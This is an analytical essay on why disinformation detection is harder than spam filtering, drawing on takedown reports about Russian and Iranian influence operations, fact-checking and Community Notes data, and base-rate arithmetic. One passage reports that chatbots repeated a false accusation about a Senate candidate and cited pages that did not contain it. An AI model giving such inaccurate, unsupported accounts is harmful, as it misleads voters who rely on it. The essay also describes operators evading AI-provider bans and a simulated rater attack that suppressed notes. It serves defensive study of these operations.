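| Contractor whose client measures audience | 10 points × $50,000 = $5,000 | $3,000 | Yes |
| Contractor whose client counts posts | 1 point × $50,000 = $500 | $3,000 | No |

How hard a state's operators try to evade detection depends on how their work is measured, not only on the state's wealth. A contractor whose client measures audience size keeps adapting after a spammer would have given up, even though the posts themselves earn nothing. If the client only counts posts, the contractor has even less reason to adapt than a spammer, because posts that nobody sees still count.

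Raising the cost of evasion can still work against a state. If the disguise cost $6,000, neither contractor would pay for it. But the client could then offer a $500,000 contract, and the platform would have to raise the cost above $50,000 to have the same effect. An email provider could roughly guess when a spammer would give up, because the spammer's income came from sales, but a platform has much less information for guessing when a government would.

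### Salaries, contracts and reports to superiors

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* exposed two operations that offer some evidence of how such operators work. The Russian one, "Dark Clark", ran a supposed research institute in Latin America called the Social Research Center. The Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines", placed articles under the names of invented journalists.

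The Dark Clark operation had ordinary payroll costs. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that its operators used ChatGPT to write reports discussing wage scales and decisions to hire and fire. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) says they hired researchers under a false name and paid their salaries. Neither source gives a total budget.

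The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to superiors whom OpenAI could not identify. Lautman notes that some of these reports exaggerated successes or took credit for events the operators had no part in. We would expect this if an operator's standing depended on the reports. But the reports claimed press coverage and political reactions, not just a number of posts. The superiors may have wanted real effects and had no good way to check them, which would make them a mixture of the two clients in the table.

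States seem to have used private companies to run several of these operations. OpenAI thought the Iranian activity looked like a commercial influence campaign for hire. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian-origin operation that appeared to be the work of a marketing company, and the posts against American data centres probably came from a private Chinese company. A contractor's interests can differ from its client's. An official denial may limit the damage a false story does, but the contractor can cite the denial in its next report to the client as proof that the story got noticed.

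More is known about Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, took over the network, according to Lautman's summary of leaked documents published by Forbidden Stories and its partners. Investigators identified more than 60 Russian operatives, who recruited journalists and paid local media to publish stories. Two companies allegedly hid the SVR's role in funding the work. Dark Clark's operators claimed credit for some of Politology's activities, but OpenAI could not establish that the same organisation ran both.

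This kind of funding avoids a weakness that spammers had. A spam-advertised shop needed a bank to process card payments from thousands of strangers, so investigators could place a test order, find the bank and complain. They can't do this with a state contractor, who needs money from only one client, and that client can route it through his own companies. Sanctions and criminal charges may still make the money harder to route.

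### Getting past detectors or going round them

Dark Clark mostly avoided them. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Social Research Center's staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians and did their research in good faith. Lautman says the center produced more than 60 articles, many of them original research. A detector of machine-made text should pass an article written by a person, and an account detector would find real people behind the work. Both results would be correct, but neither would reveal who was in charge.

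The operation's Peruvian hoax was even harder to detect from its published results. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators claimed that they wrote to schools in May 2026 while posing as Lima's education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, the Ukrainian nationalist whom Russian propaganda uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. The operators reported that some schools complied and sent photographs. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to them.

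If the schools did hold the events, a system that checks claims against evidence could have confirmed that part of the story. The operators deceived the schools by email, which no social media detector would have seen. Sender authentication, a spam defence, might have helped by exposing a forged government domain, but it would have passed an email from a similar-looking domain that the operators owned.

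Other parts of Dark Clark depended on fabricated media. Johnson describes a fake recording of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia, a supposed water company employee said the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The Bolivian government issued a denial, which suggests the recording had already spread. A detector of synthetic audio might have caught these clips, but it would also have had to work on compressed copies passed from phone to phone.

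Between July 2025 and October 2026, the Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. Its operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign gets into public discussion. The operators had the same AI tools in both cases, so the choice of channel probably explains much of the difference.

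But an article in a real outlet counts as entering public discussion almost by definition, so its higher rating doesn't show that many people read it. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk, but Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. At least one article appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff don't review posts before publication.

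The editors who did review submissions also acted as filters, and language models helped the operators get past them. Darren Linvill, whom Bot Mutiny quotes from an NPR interview, thinks AI made the Iranian operation's writing seem authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Operators who avoid a platform's detector can therefore still have to deceive an editor. An editor usually learns more about a writer than a platform does, but can also be easier to test, because after a rejection the operator has to do little more than write another pitch.

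Storm-1516, another Russian operation, had spread its stories about Zelenskyy through influencers and other real users, whom a detector of fake accounts should not flag. In October 2026 it used a more direct method, a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, more than 850,000 people saw the video on its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Either X's defences missed the video for that long, or X failed to act on a warning. The operation can do well even if X misses only a few such posts.

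The claim persisted after the account was gone. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated it when the monitoring company NewsGuard asked about Talarico. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation. There was still little reliable reporting on the claim, a situation researchers call a data void. NewsGuard's test shows that the chatbots could repeat the claim, but not how many voters asked them about it. It is also unclear whether Storm-1516 meant the claim to reach chatbots or was lucky.

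Operators seem to use journalists and influencers to borrow their audiences and credibility, which would be attractive even if no platform could detect fake accounts. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a false persona that placed articles in real alternative news sites in 2016, unwitting freelance journalists whom Russia recruited in 2020, and payments to American influencers in 2024. Better detection may have made this tactic more attractive, but these cases don't show by how much.

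### What states can afford and what they get wrong

A government can keep paying for a campaign that would have bankrupted a spammer. The Stop News operation came back after OpenAI first exposed it in 2024, and its operators tried other companies' AI tools to make videos. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) reports that Russian-linked operators have also used DeepSeek, a Chinese model. A state that doesn't want to depend on any company can run an open model on its own machines. Losing an account with an AI developer may delay such an operator by a few days.

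In practice, operators have often preferred convenience. Dark Clark's operators used virtual private networks to get around OpenAI's ban on Russian users, then gave ChatGPT details of their staff's pay. Lautman cites an investigation that found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions linked to Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic. A carefully run intelligence operation could have kept this information on its own computers. These operators did not, which suggests they either expected no serious consequences or gave little thought to getting caught.

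They can be careless about their public work too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community based in Israel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the institute listed at least three of the council's current and former experts. None of them had heard of it, so anyone could have exposed the list by emailing them. Much of the institute's academic work also appeared to be copied and credited to the wrong people.

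Most operations also reach few people. OpenAI has exposed 30 operations in two and a half years, and Johnson reports that few rated above 1 or 2 on the six-point scale; Dark Clark was the first to reach 5. This record includes only operations that used OpenAI's models and got caught, so it could leave out the most careful ones. Still, it suggests that state backing doesn't usually produce a formidable opponent. Platforms probably face many operators who behave like the contractor paid by the post, and a few who are much more determined.

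### How many misses a defender can afford

The few messages that get past a filter matter more for disinformation than they did for spam. A spammer earns his income from many small sales, so a filter that blocks 90% of his messages cuts that income by about 90%. Each spam message that gets through wastes a few seconds of one person's time and usually goes no further. A disinformation operation that needs only one story to spread widely can still succeed when filters block 90% of its stories.

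Vlahčević Lisinski cites a NewsGuard count of 34 false claims that Storm-1516 published about France and Germany from January 2025, which together drew 274 million views. Suppose an operation publishes 34 stories and a detector stops each one independently with the same probability. The table shows the chance that at least one story spreads widely if every story that gets past the detector does, and if only one in 20 of them does. The probabilities are illustrative.

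| Share of stories the detector stops | Every surviving story spreads | One in 20 surviving stories spreads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83% |
| 90% | 97% | 16% |
| 99% | 29% | 2% |

A detector that stops 90% of stories is almost useless against an operation that needs only one success if every story that gets through spreads. If only one in 20 of those stories spreads, the same detector cuts the operation's chance of success from 83% to 16%. The share of stories a detector can acceptably miss therefore depends on what happens to them afterward, which tests of detectors rarely measure.

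The research on Storm-1516 by Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub gives the first column only limited support. The stories it studied averaged 8% of the conversation about Zelenskyy in their first week, but the researchers chose well-documented stories, which are more likely to be the successful ones, so 8% is not typical. The 274 million views average about 8 million per claim, but a few hits could account for most of them while many claims failed. For ordinary posts, the second column probably overstates the operators' success, since most tweets in the Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter disclosed in 2022 got no likes.

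The independence assumption is also doubtful. If a detector misses one story because of a weakness in its design, it may well miss the next ten for the same reason. The operation would then be more likely to succeed several times in a row, although its chance of succeeding at least once could be lower than the table shows.

Late detection also helps less against disinformation than against spam. In the Storm study, 10% of visits to the pharmacy came between a week and a month after the spam went out, so closing the shop after several days would still have prevented some sales. X suspended the account behind the Talarico video after a day, but 850,000 people had already seen it. A test that counted this as a successful catch would leave out those views, so the share of views that a detector prevents would be a better measure than the share of posts it eventually flags.

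Removing a false story from one platform may not stop it from spreading. A spam filter protects its own users whatever other providers do, but a social platform can remove a story and then receive it again from users who read it elsewhere. Vlahčević Lisinski reports that Storm-1516's claims move from X to Telegram within hours, and that Telegram has no system for reporting disinformation.

### Reach and persuasion

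All this assumes that a widely seen story does harm, but the evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of reach. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of influence campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question. View counts don't measure that effect, because the people who watched the Talarico video included opponents who already disliked him and others who wanted to debunk it.

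Comparing people who saw a story with people who did not would also be misleading, because platforms tend to show political material to people who already engage with similar views. The two groups would probably have disagreed about Talarico before the video appeared. The Chinese posts about data centres have the same problem. CyberScoop quotes Ben Nimmo of OpenAI as saying that the operation had jumped onto a genuine existing debate. If American opposition to data centres then grew, the posts might have contributed nothing.

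Linvill argues that persuasion may be the wrong test. In the interview that Jackson and Hendrix published, he said Storm-1516 tries to change what people talk about, and that policymakers may mistake the resulting conversation for public opinion. An operation could then influence their decisions without changing any voter's mind. This is plausible, but the Clemson study's post counts don't show whether any policymaker made that mistake.

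An email provider can estimate how much of its users' time a missed spam message wastes. A platform has no such estimate for a false story, and it cannot treat weak evidence that false stories persuade people as evidence that missing one is harmless. It still has to choose a threshold for removing posts, and lowering that threshold to catch the one story that might matter will also remove posts by people who have done nothing wrong.

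## Whether reliable labels exist and errors can be borne

To catch more disinformation without flagging more honest posts, a platform needs a better detector, and building one requires new examples labelled as harmful or legitimate. Email providers got such labels with little effort. Spam is mail that the recipient doesn't want, so the recipient is the best judge of it, and reporting it takes one click. Users can correct both a filter's misses and its false alarms, as Cormack describes. Each mailbox can also have its own filter, so the same newsletter can be blocked for one person and delivered to another.

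Even these labels contained errors. Cormack cites a study in which Hotmail users misclassified 3% of a random selection of their incoming mail. In another, volunteers made 357,380 judgments about a shared collection of 92,186 messages and disagreed with one another about 10% of the time. Filters still worked well, partly because spam was common enough that the many correct labels outweighed the few wrong ones.

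Nobody can label disinformation with the authority that email recipients have to label spam. A reader can say that she dislikes or doubts a post, but that doesn't settle whether it is false or whether a government paid for it.

### Who can label disinformation

Professional fact-checkers are the obvious source of labels, but they are slow. In *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025), the average time from a claim's arrival to a published fact-check was 2.92 days. That is too slow to stop most stories from spreading but fast enough for monthly retraining, if the disinformation operators haven't changed their methods in the meantime.

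Fact-checkers also cover few claims. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) analyses 214,646 fact-checks from January 2019 to April 2024, or about 110 a day worldwide. Software can extend their work by finding copies of claims they have already checked. Meta applied fact-checking labels to 49.3 million pieces of content in the EU in 2025, according to *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026). But copies are less useful than new examples for retraining a detector, because they mostly repeat its existing training data.

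A detector also has to learn what legitimate posts look like, but only 4.3% of the fact-checks in that collection rated a claim true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied posts that users of X had asked its chatbot, Grok, to verify. Where Grok gave a true or false verdict, it rated 51.4% of the posts true. Posts that are true but look doubtful are the legitimate examples a detector most needs, and fact-checkers rarely label them. Volunteers on X had written 2,981 notes vouching for posts in the sample, but X's rules don't allow such notes to be displayed.

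Fact-checkers often disagree, too. Wack and Warren cite a test in which three professionals hired to rate 188 posts agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. *@Grok Is This True?*, from the same line of research, reports 64.0% agreement on a sample of 100 posts. People had asked chatbots about posts like these because they were unsure of them, so agreement on ordinary posts may be higher.

Crowd notes are the main alternative. On X, volunteers write notes about misleading posts and rate each other's notes, and X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The median note appears 18.1 hours after the post, according to research cited in *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026), while half of a typical post's reposts come within 6.25 hours. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that X had displayed only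 10.0% of 437,396 notes. As more ratings came in, 30.2% of the displayed notes later disappeared, so a detector could be trained on a label that the crowd later withdrew.

Coverage varies by language and platform. *Community Notes* (2025) reports that 24.26% of Serbian notes reached "helpful" status but only 5.83% of Polish ones, although Russian operations have repeatedly targeted Poland. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) checked posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had debunked. Notes appeared on 20.5% of those posts on X and 3.0% on Instagram, where Meta's notes programme is newer.

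Replies offer a faster signal. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that 99.3% of posts with notes received at least one fact-checking reply within two hours. But so did 79.4% of posts in a small comparison group that had neither notes nor requests for one. Having at least one such reply therefore raises the odds that a post is in the group with notes by only 25%. The number of replies is more informative, but someone with many accounts can inflate it.

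Platform investigators label accounts instead of claims. Once they identify a network, they can label all its posts at once, but identifying it takes time. In a hypothetical scenario from a 2020 paper by Brookings, a Washington research institute, fake accounts claim on Election Day that polling stations have closed. Reporters disprove the story within half an hour, but by then real people have repeated it, and the platform has to work out which accounts belong to the attackers.

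Investigators' labels also cover only the networks they have found. If existing detectors helped find those networks, retraining on the labels could make the next detector better at catching the same kind of operation but no better at catching others. Outsiders can seldom measure how often investigators would disagree about a label, because platforms keep most of the evidence private.

Language models are much faster than any of these groups and can label almost any number of posts. In the test on 188 posts, labels from Grok-3, a model that xAI has since replaced, matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. On the sample of 100 posts, the rate for the Grok bot on X was 54.5%, well below the human figure of 64.0%. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that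 supplying selected evidence improved the verdicts of 15 models tested on more than 6,000 political claims.

Some of a model's apparent mistakes are mistakes in the human labels. In *NewsBench* (2026), an AI judge tended to reject claims that experts had accepted. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 of these cases and decided that the AI judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in 60% of them. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

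Crowd labels no longer come only from people. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. People still rate the notes, which is an important check. But if similar models write the notes and power the detectors, the notes and detectors may share mistakes, so their agreement will be weaker evidence than it looks.

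### Misleading truths, disputed claims and false reports

Hiring more labellers would not help much with true posts that mislead, such as the genuine Reuters articles in the Dmitriev campaign. If such posts are labelled as disinformation, a detector trained only on their text may learn to flag the same articles when Reuters posts them. The labels have to cover the account and the context as well as the text.

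Even then, people have to judge what a reader would infer. Arora and colleagues faced this problem when they tested whether notes written on X could be reused on Bluesky, another social network. They counted a note as applicable if it would keep a reasonable reader from being misled, even if the post was not strictly false. Two annotators agreed on 92.8% of 11,900 pairs of claims and posts, but most pairs were easy to reject. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.573.

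Disputed claims are also difficult because the evidence may not settle them. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts each judged the same five claims using the same research abstracts. They still disagreed after several rounds of changes to the task, and in 20 of the 25 judgments they found no relevant evidence. A majority vote would produce a label for each claim but hide the uncertainty. Marking such claims as unresolved and training the detector to leave them alone would be more honest, but operators could then take advantage by spreading claims of this kind.

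*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites research showing that accurate crowd notes are less likely to appear on polarising subjects such as national elections. A detector trained on displayed notes would therefore have the fewest examples from the subjects that interest state operators most.

Organised false reporting is an attack on the labels. Opponents of a politician can mass-report her posts as disinformation, and a detector that learns from reports may start to flag her supporters too. This resembles the poisoning of SpamBayes, but the damage would affect more than one user.

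Community Notes has a defence against this. Its algorithm treats each rating as approximately

rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub>f<sub>n</sub>,

where μ is the general tendency to give high ratings, i<sub>u</sub> is the rater's leniency, i<sub>n</sub> is the note's helpfulness, and f<sub>u</sub> and f<sub>n</sub> are the biases of the rater and the note. If only one political side likes a note, the algorithm attributes the praise to shared bias. Under the basic rule, it publishes a note only if i<sub>n</sub> is above 0.4 and f<sub>n</sub> lies between −0.5 and 0.5. It also ignores raters who often contradict the consensus.

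In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's public code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. When about 12% of the raters consistently marked down good notes, the algorithm published no helpful notes. By that point, the dishonest raters had shifted the consensus too far for the algorithm to identify them.

In the simulation, 12% was about 1,300 accounts. Among Meta's 1.4 million contributors in the United States, it would be 168,000. An operator trying to suppress a few notes in a small country would probably need far fewer. Meta told its Oversight Board that it had detected no coordinated gaming so far, according to the Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026). Meta requires contributors to have an account more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication.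 A patient government can meet those requirements, but they make each false rater more expensive, much as phone checks did for Gmail accounts.

### What a flag means when disinformation is rare

Suppose the labels are good and a platform has trained a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. It runs the detector on 100 million posts, of which 1 in 1,000 is disinformation. The detector flags 95,000 of the 100,000 disinformation posts. It also flags 1% of the 99.9 million legitimate posts, which is 999,000, so only about 9% of the posts it flags are disinformation.

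In general, if π is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The table applies this to 100 million items in four situations.

| Situation | Base rate | Detection rate | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, new detector | 0.1% | 95% | 1% | 95,000 | 999,000 | 9% |
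| Disinformation, after opponents adapt | 0.1% | 60% | 1% | 60,000 | 999,000 | 6% |
| Disinformation, far fewer false alarms | 0.1% | 95% | 0.095% | 95,000 | 95,000 | 50% |
| Email, half of it spam | 50% | 95% | 1% | 47.5 million | 500,000 | 99% |

The same detector's flags are correct 99% of the time on email and 9% of the time on posts. Catching more disinformation would barely raise the share for posts, which would still be about 9% at a detection rate of 100%. For half the flags to be correct, the platform has to cut the false positive rate by more than nine-tenths, to about 0.095%, without missing any more disinformation.

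The base rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and for some subjects it is much too low. PPC Land's *TikTok leads platforms in misinformation exposure, new EU study reveals* describes a survey of posts in four European countries. On subjects such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine, about 20% of what TikTok users saw was misleading or false. At a base rate of 20%, 96% of the detector's flags would be right.

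That figure weights posts by how many people saw them and includes honest mistakes, so the share that states produce is presumably much smaller. The false positive rate would probably rise, since an accurate post about vaccine side effects looks more like disinformation than a holiday photograph does. If it rose to 10%, about 70% of flags would be right. That is still much better than 9%, so it makes sense to concentrate detectors on subjects where false stories are common.

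A second type of evidence can help even more. Suppose an account detector catches 80% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones, and the platform acts only when both detectors agree. If their errors are independent, together they flag 76,000 harmful posts and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so 88% of the flags are correct. In practice the errors will overlap, for instance when honest campaigners coordinate their posts.

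Rarity also makes labelling errors more damaging. Suppose reviewers label all 100 million posts and, like the Hotmail users, get 3% wrong in each direction. They correctly label 97,000 posts as disinformation but also give that label to almost 3 million legitimate posts. About 97% of the posts labelled disinformation are then legitimate. With mail that was half spam, the same error rate would make only 3% of the spam labels wrong. Developers can avoid this by labelling only posts that somebody already suspects, but the detector then learns little about operations that nobody suspected.

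### What a wrong flag costs

Wrongly filtering an email can do harm. Cormack contrasts an airline's advertising, which hardly anyone would miss, with a message from one's spouse to "come home right away". But the recipient can usually search the spam folder, and the sender can telephone. The person harmed by the mistake often also benefits from the filter and can correct the mistake.

When a platform wrongly removes a political post, everyone who would have read it loses it. The author didn't choose the detector, and restoring the post a week after an election does little good. If the platform in the example removed every flagged post, it would delete more than ten legitimate posts for each piece of disinformation, and nearly 17 after opponents had adapted. That could be justified only if missing one piece of disinformation did more harm than deleting all those legitimate posts. The email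 filter in the table catches 95 spam messages for each legitimate one it blocks, yet designers of spam filters still worried mainly about false alarms.

Critics of detection also object to the power it gives to whoever defines disinformation. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, cites a United Nations expert's warning about broad laws against "fake news". Governments have used such laws as a pretext for censoring journalists and dissidents. A government that can demand removals can silence its critics without an accurate detector, and could use an inaccurate one as an excuse for doing so.

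Defenders of detection reply that a flag need not lead to removal and can, for example, send a post to a human reviewer. Reviewing all 1,094,000 flagged posts at two minutes each would take about 4,560 eight-hour shifts. Reviewing only the 1% with the most views would take about 46. Since most posts from influence operations reach almost nobody, the second plan might catch much of what matters, although the most viewed posts may already have done their damage before anyone reviews them.

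A platform can also label a post and leave it up. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found that notes reduced reposts, especially when they appeared early. Notes that appeared after 47 hours were followed by faster growth in views, perhaps because they drew attention to old posts. But the evidence is inconsistent. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) mentions a research team that first reported a 61% reduction in the spread of misleading posts and later found no effect on engagement. Wack and Warren also cite experiments in which fact-checks and similar measures made people trust accurate information less.

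Reduced ranking is less drastic than removal and easier to reverse, and the Oversight Board has recommended it as a more proportionate response. But an author may not notice that a post has been demoted, so a mistake may go uncorrected. The reply to the free-expression objection is therefore strongest for human review and weakest for automatic demotion. A detector whose flags are right 9% of the time can help decide which posts a person reviews first, but a platform should not let it automatically demote nearly a million honest posts.

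### Who labels and acts now

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced it was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States and introducing community notes. A "false" rating from fact-checkers had reduced a post's distribution, and the post's author could appeal the rating. A community note does not affect distribution, and the Oversight Board reported that authors could not appeal one. Meta says in its *Community Notes PAO* that it still removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes.

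Meta still pays fact-checkers in other countries, but in September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board objected, partly because notes often rely on fact-checks. Meta told Mantzarlis that notes now appear on twice as many American posts a day as fact-checking labels did. Mündges, an advocate for fact-checkers, compares the 50,000 notes published in the United States over a year and a half with the 49.3 million items labelled in the EU in one year. His comparison overstates the difference in human effort, because software applied most of the European labels to copies of fact-checked items, but readers of those copies still saw a warning.

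The American government has withdrawn from much of this work. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation that April. Platforms lost a source of leads about who was behind suspicious accounts, the kind of label they find hardest to produce from posts alone.

The EU has moved the other way. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* reports that the EU's code on disinformation became part of that system in July 2025, with annual audits for signatories. The European Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA later that year, in part for obstructing researchers' access to data. Access is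 still a problem. The October issue of EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) describes how slow regulators and resistance from platforms stalled requests by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group. It also reports that Poland and the UK have set up national centres to counter disinformation.

Regulators' powers still vary by country. The December issue of EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) says that Spain's regulator lacked the power to press platforms during the November election, when claims of electoral fraud made up a quarter of the disinformation fact-checkers debunked. France's regulator, Arcom, ordered Meta, Telegram and X to block accounts belonging to Russian media and public figures under EU sanctions. To enforce that order, a platform has to establish who owns an account, but nobody has to decide whether its posts are true.
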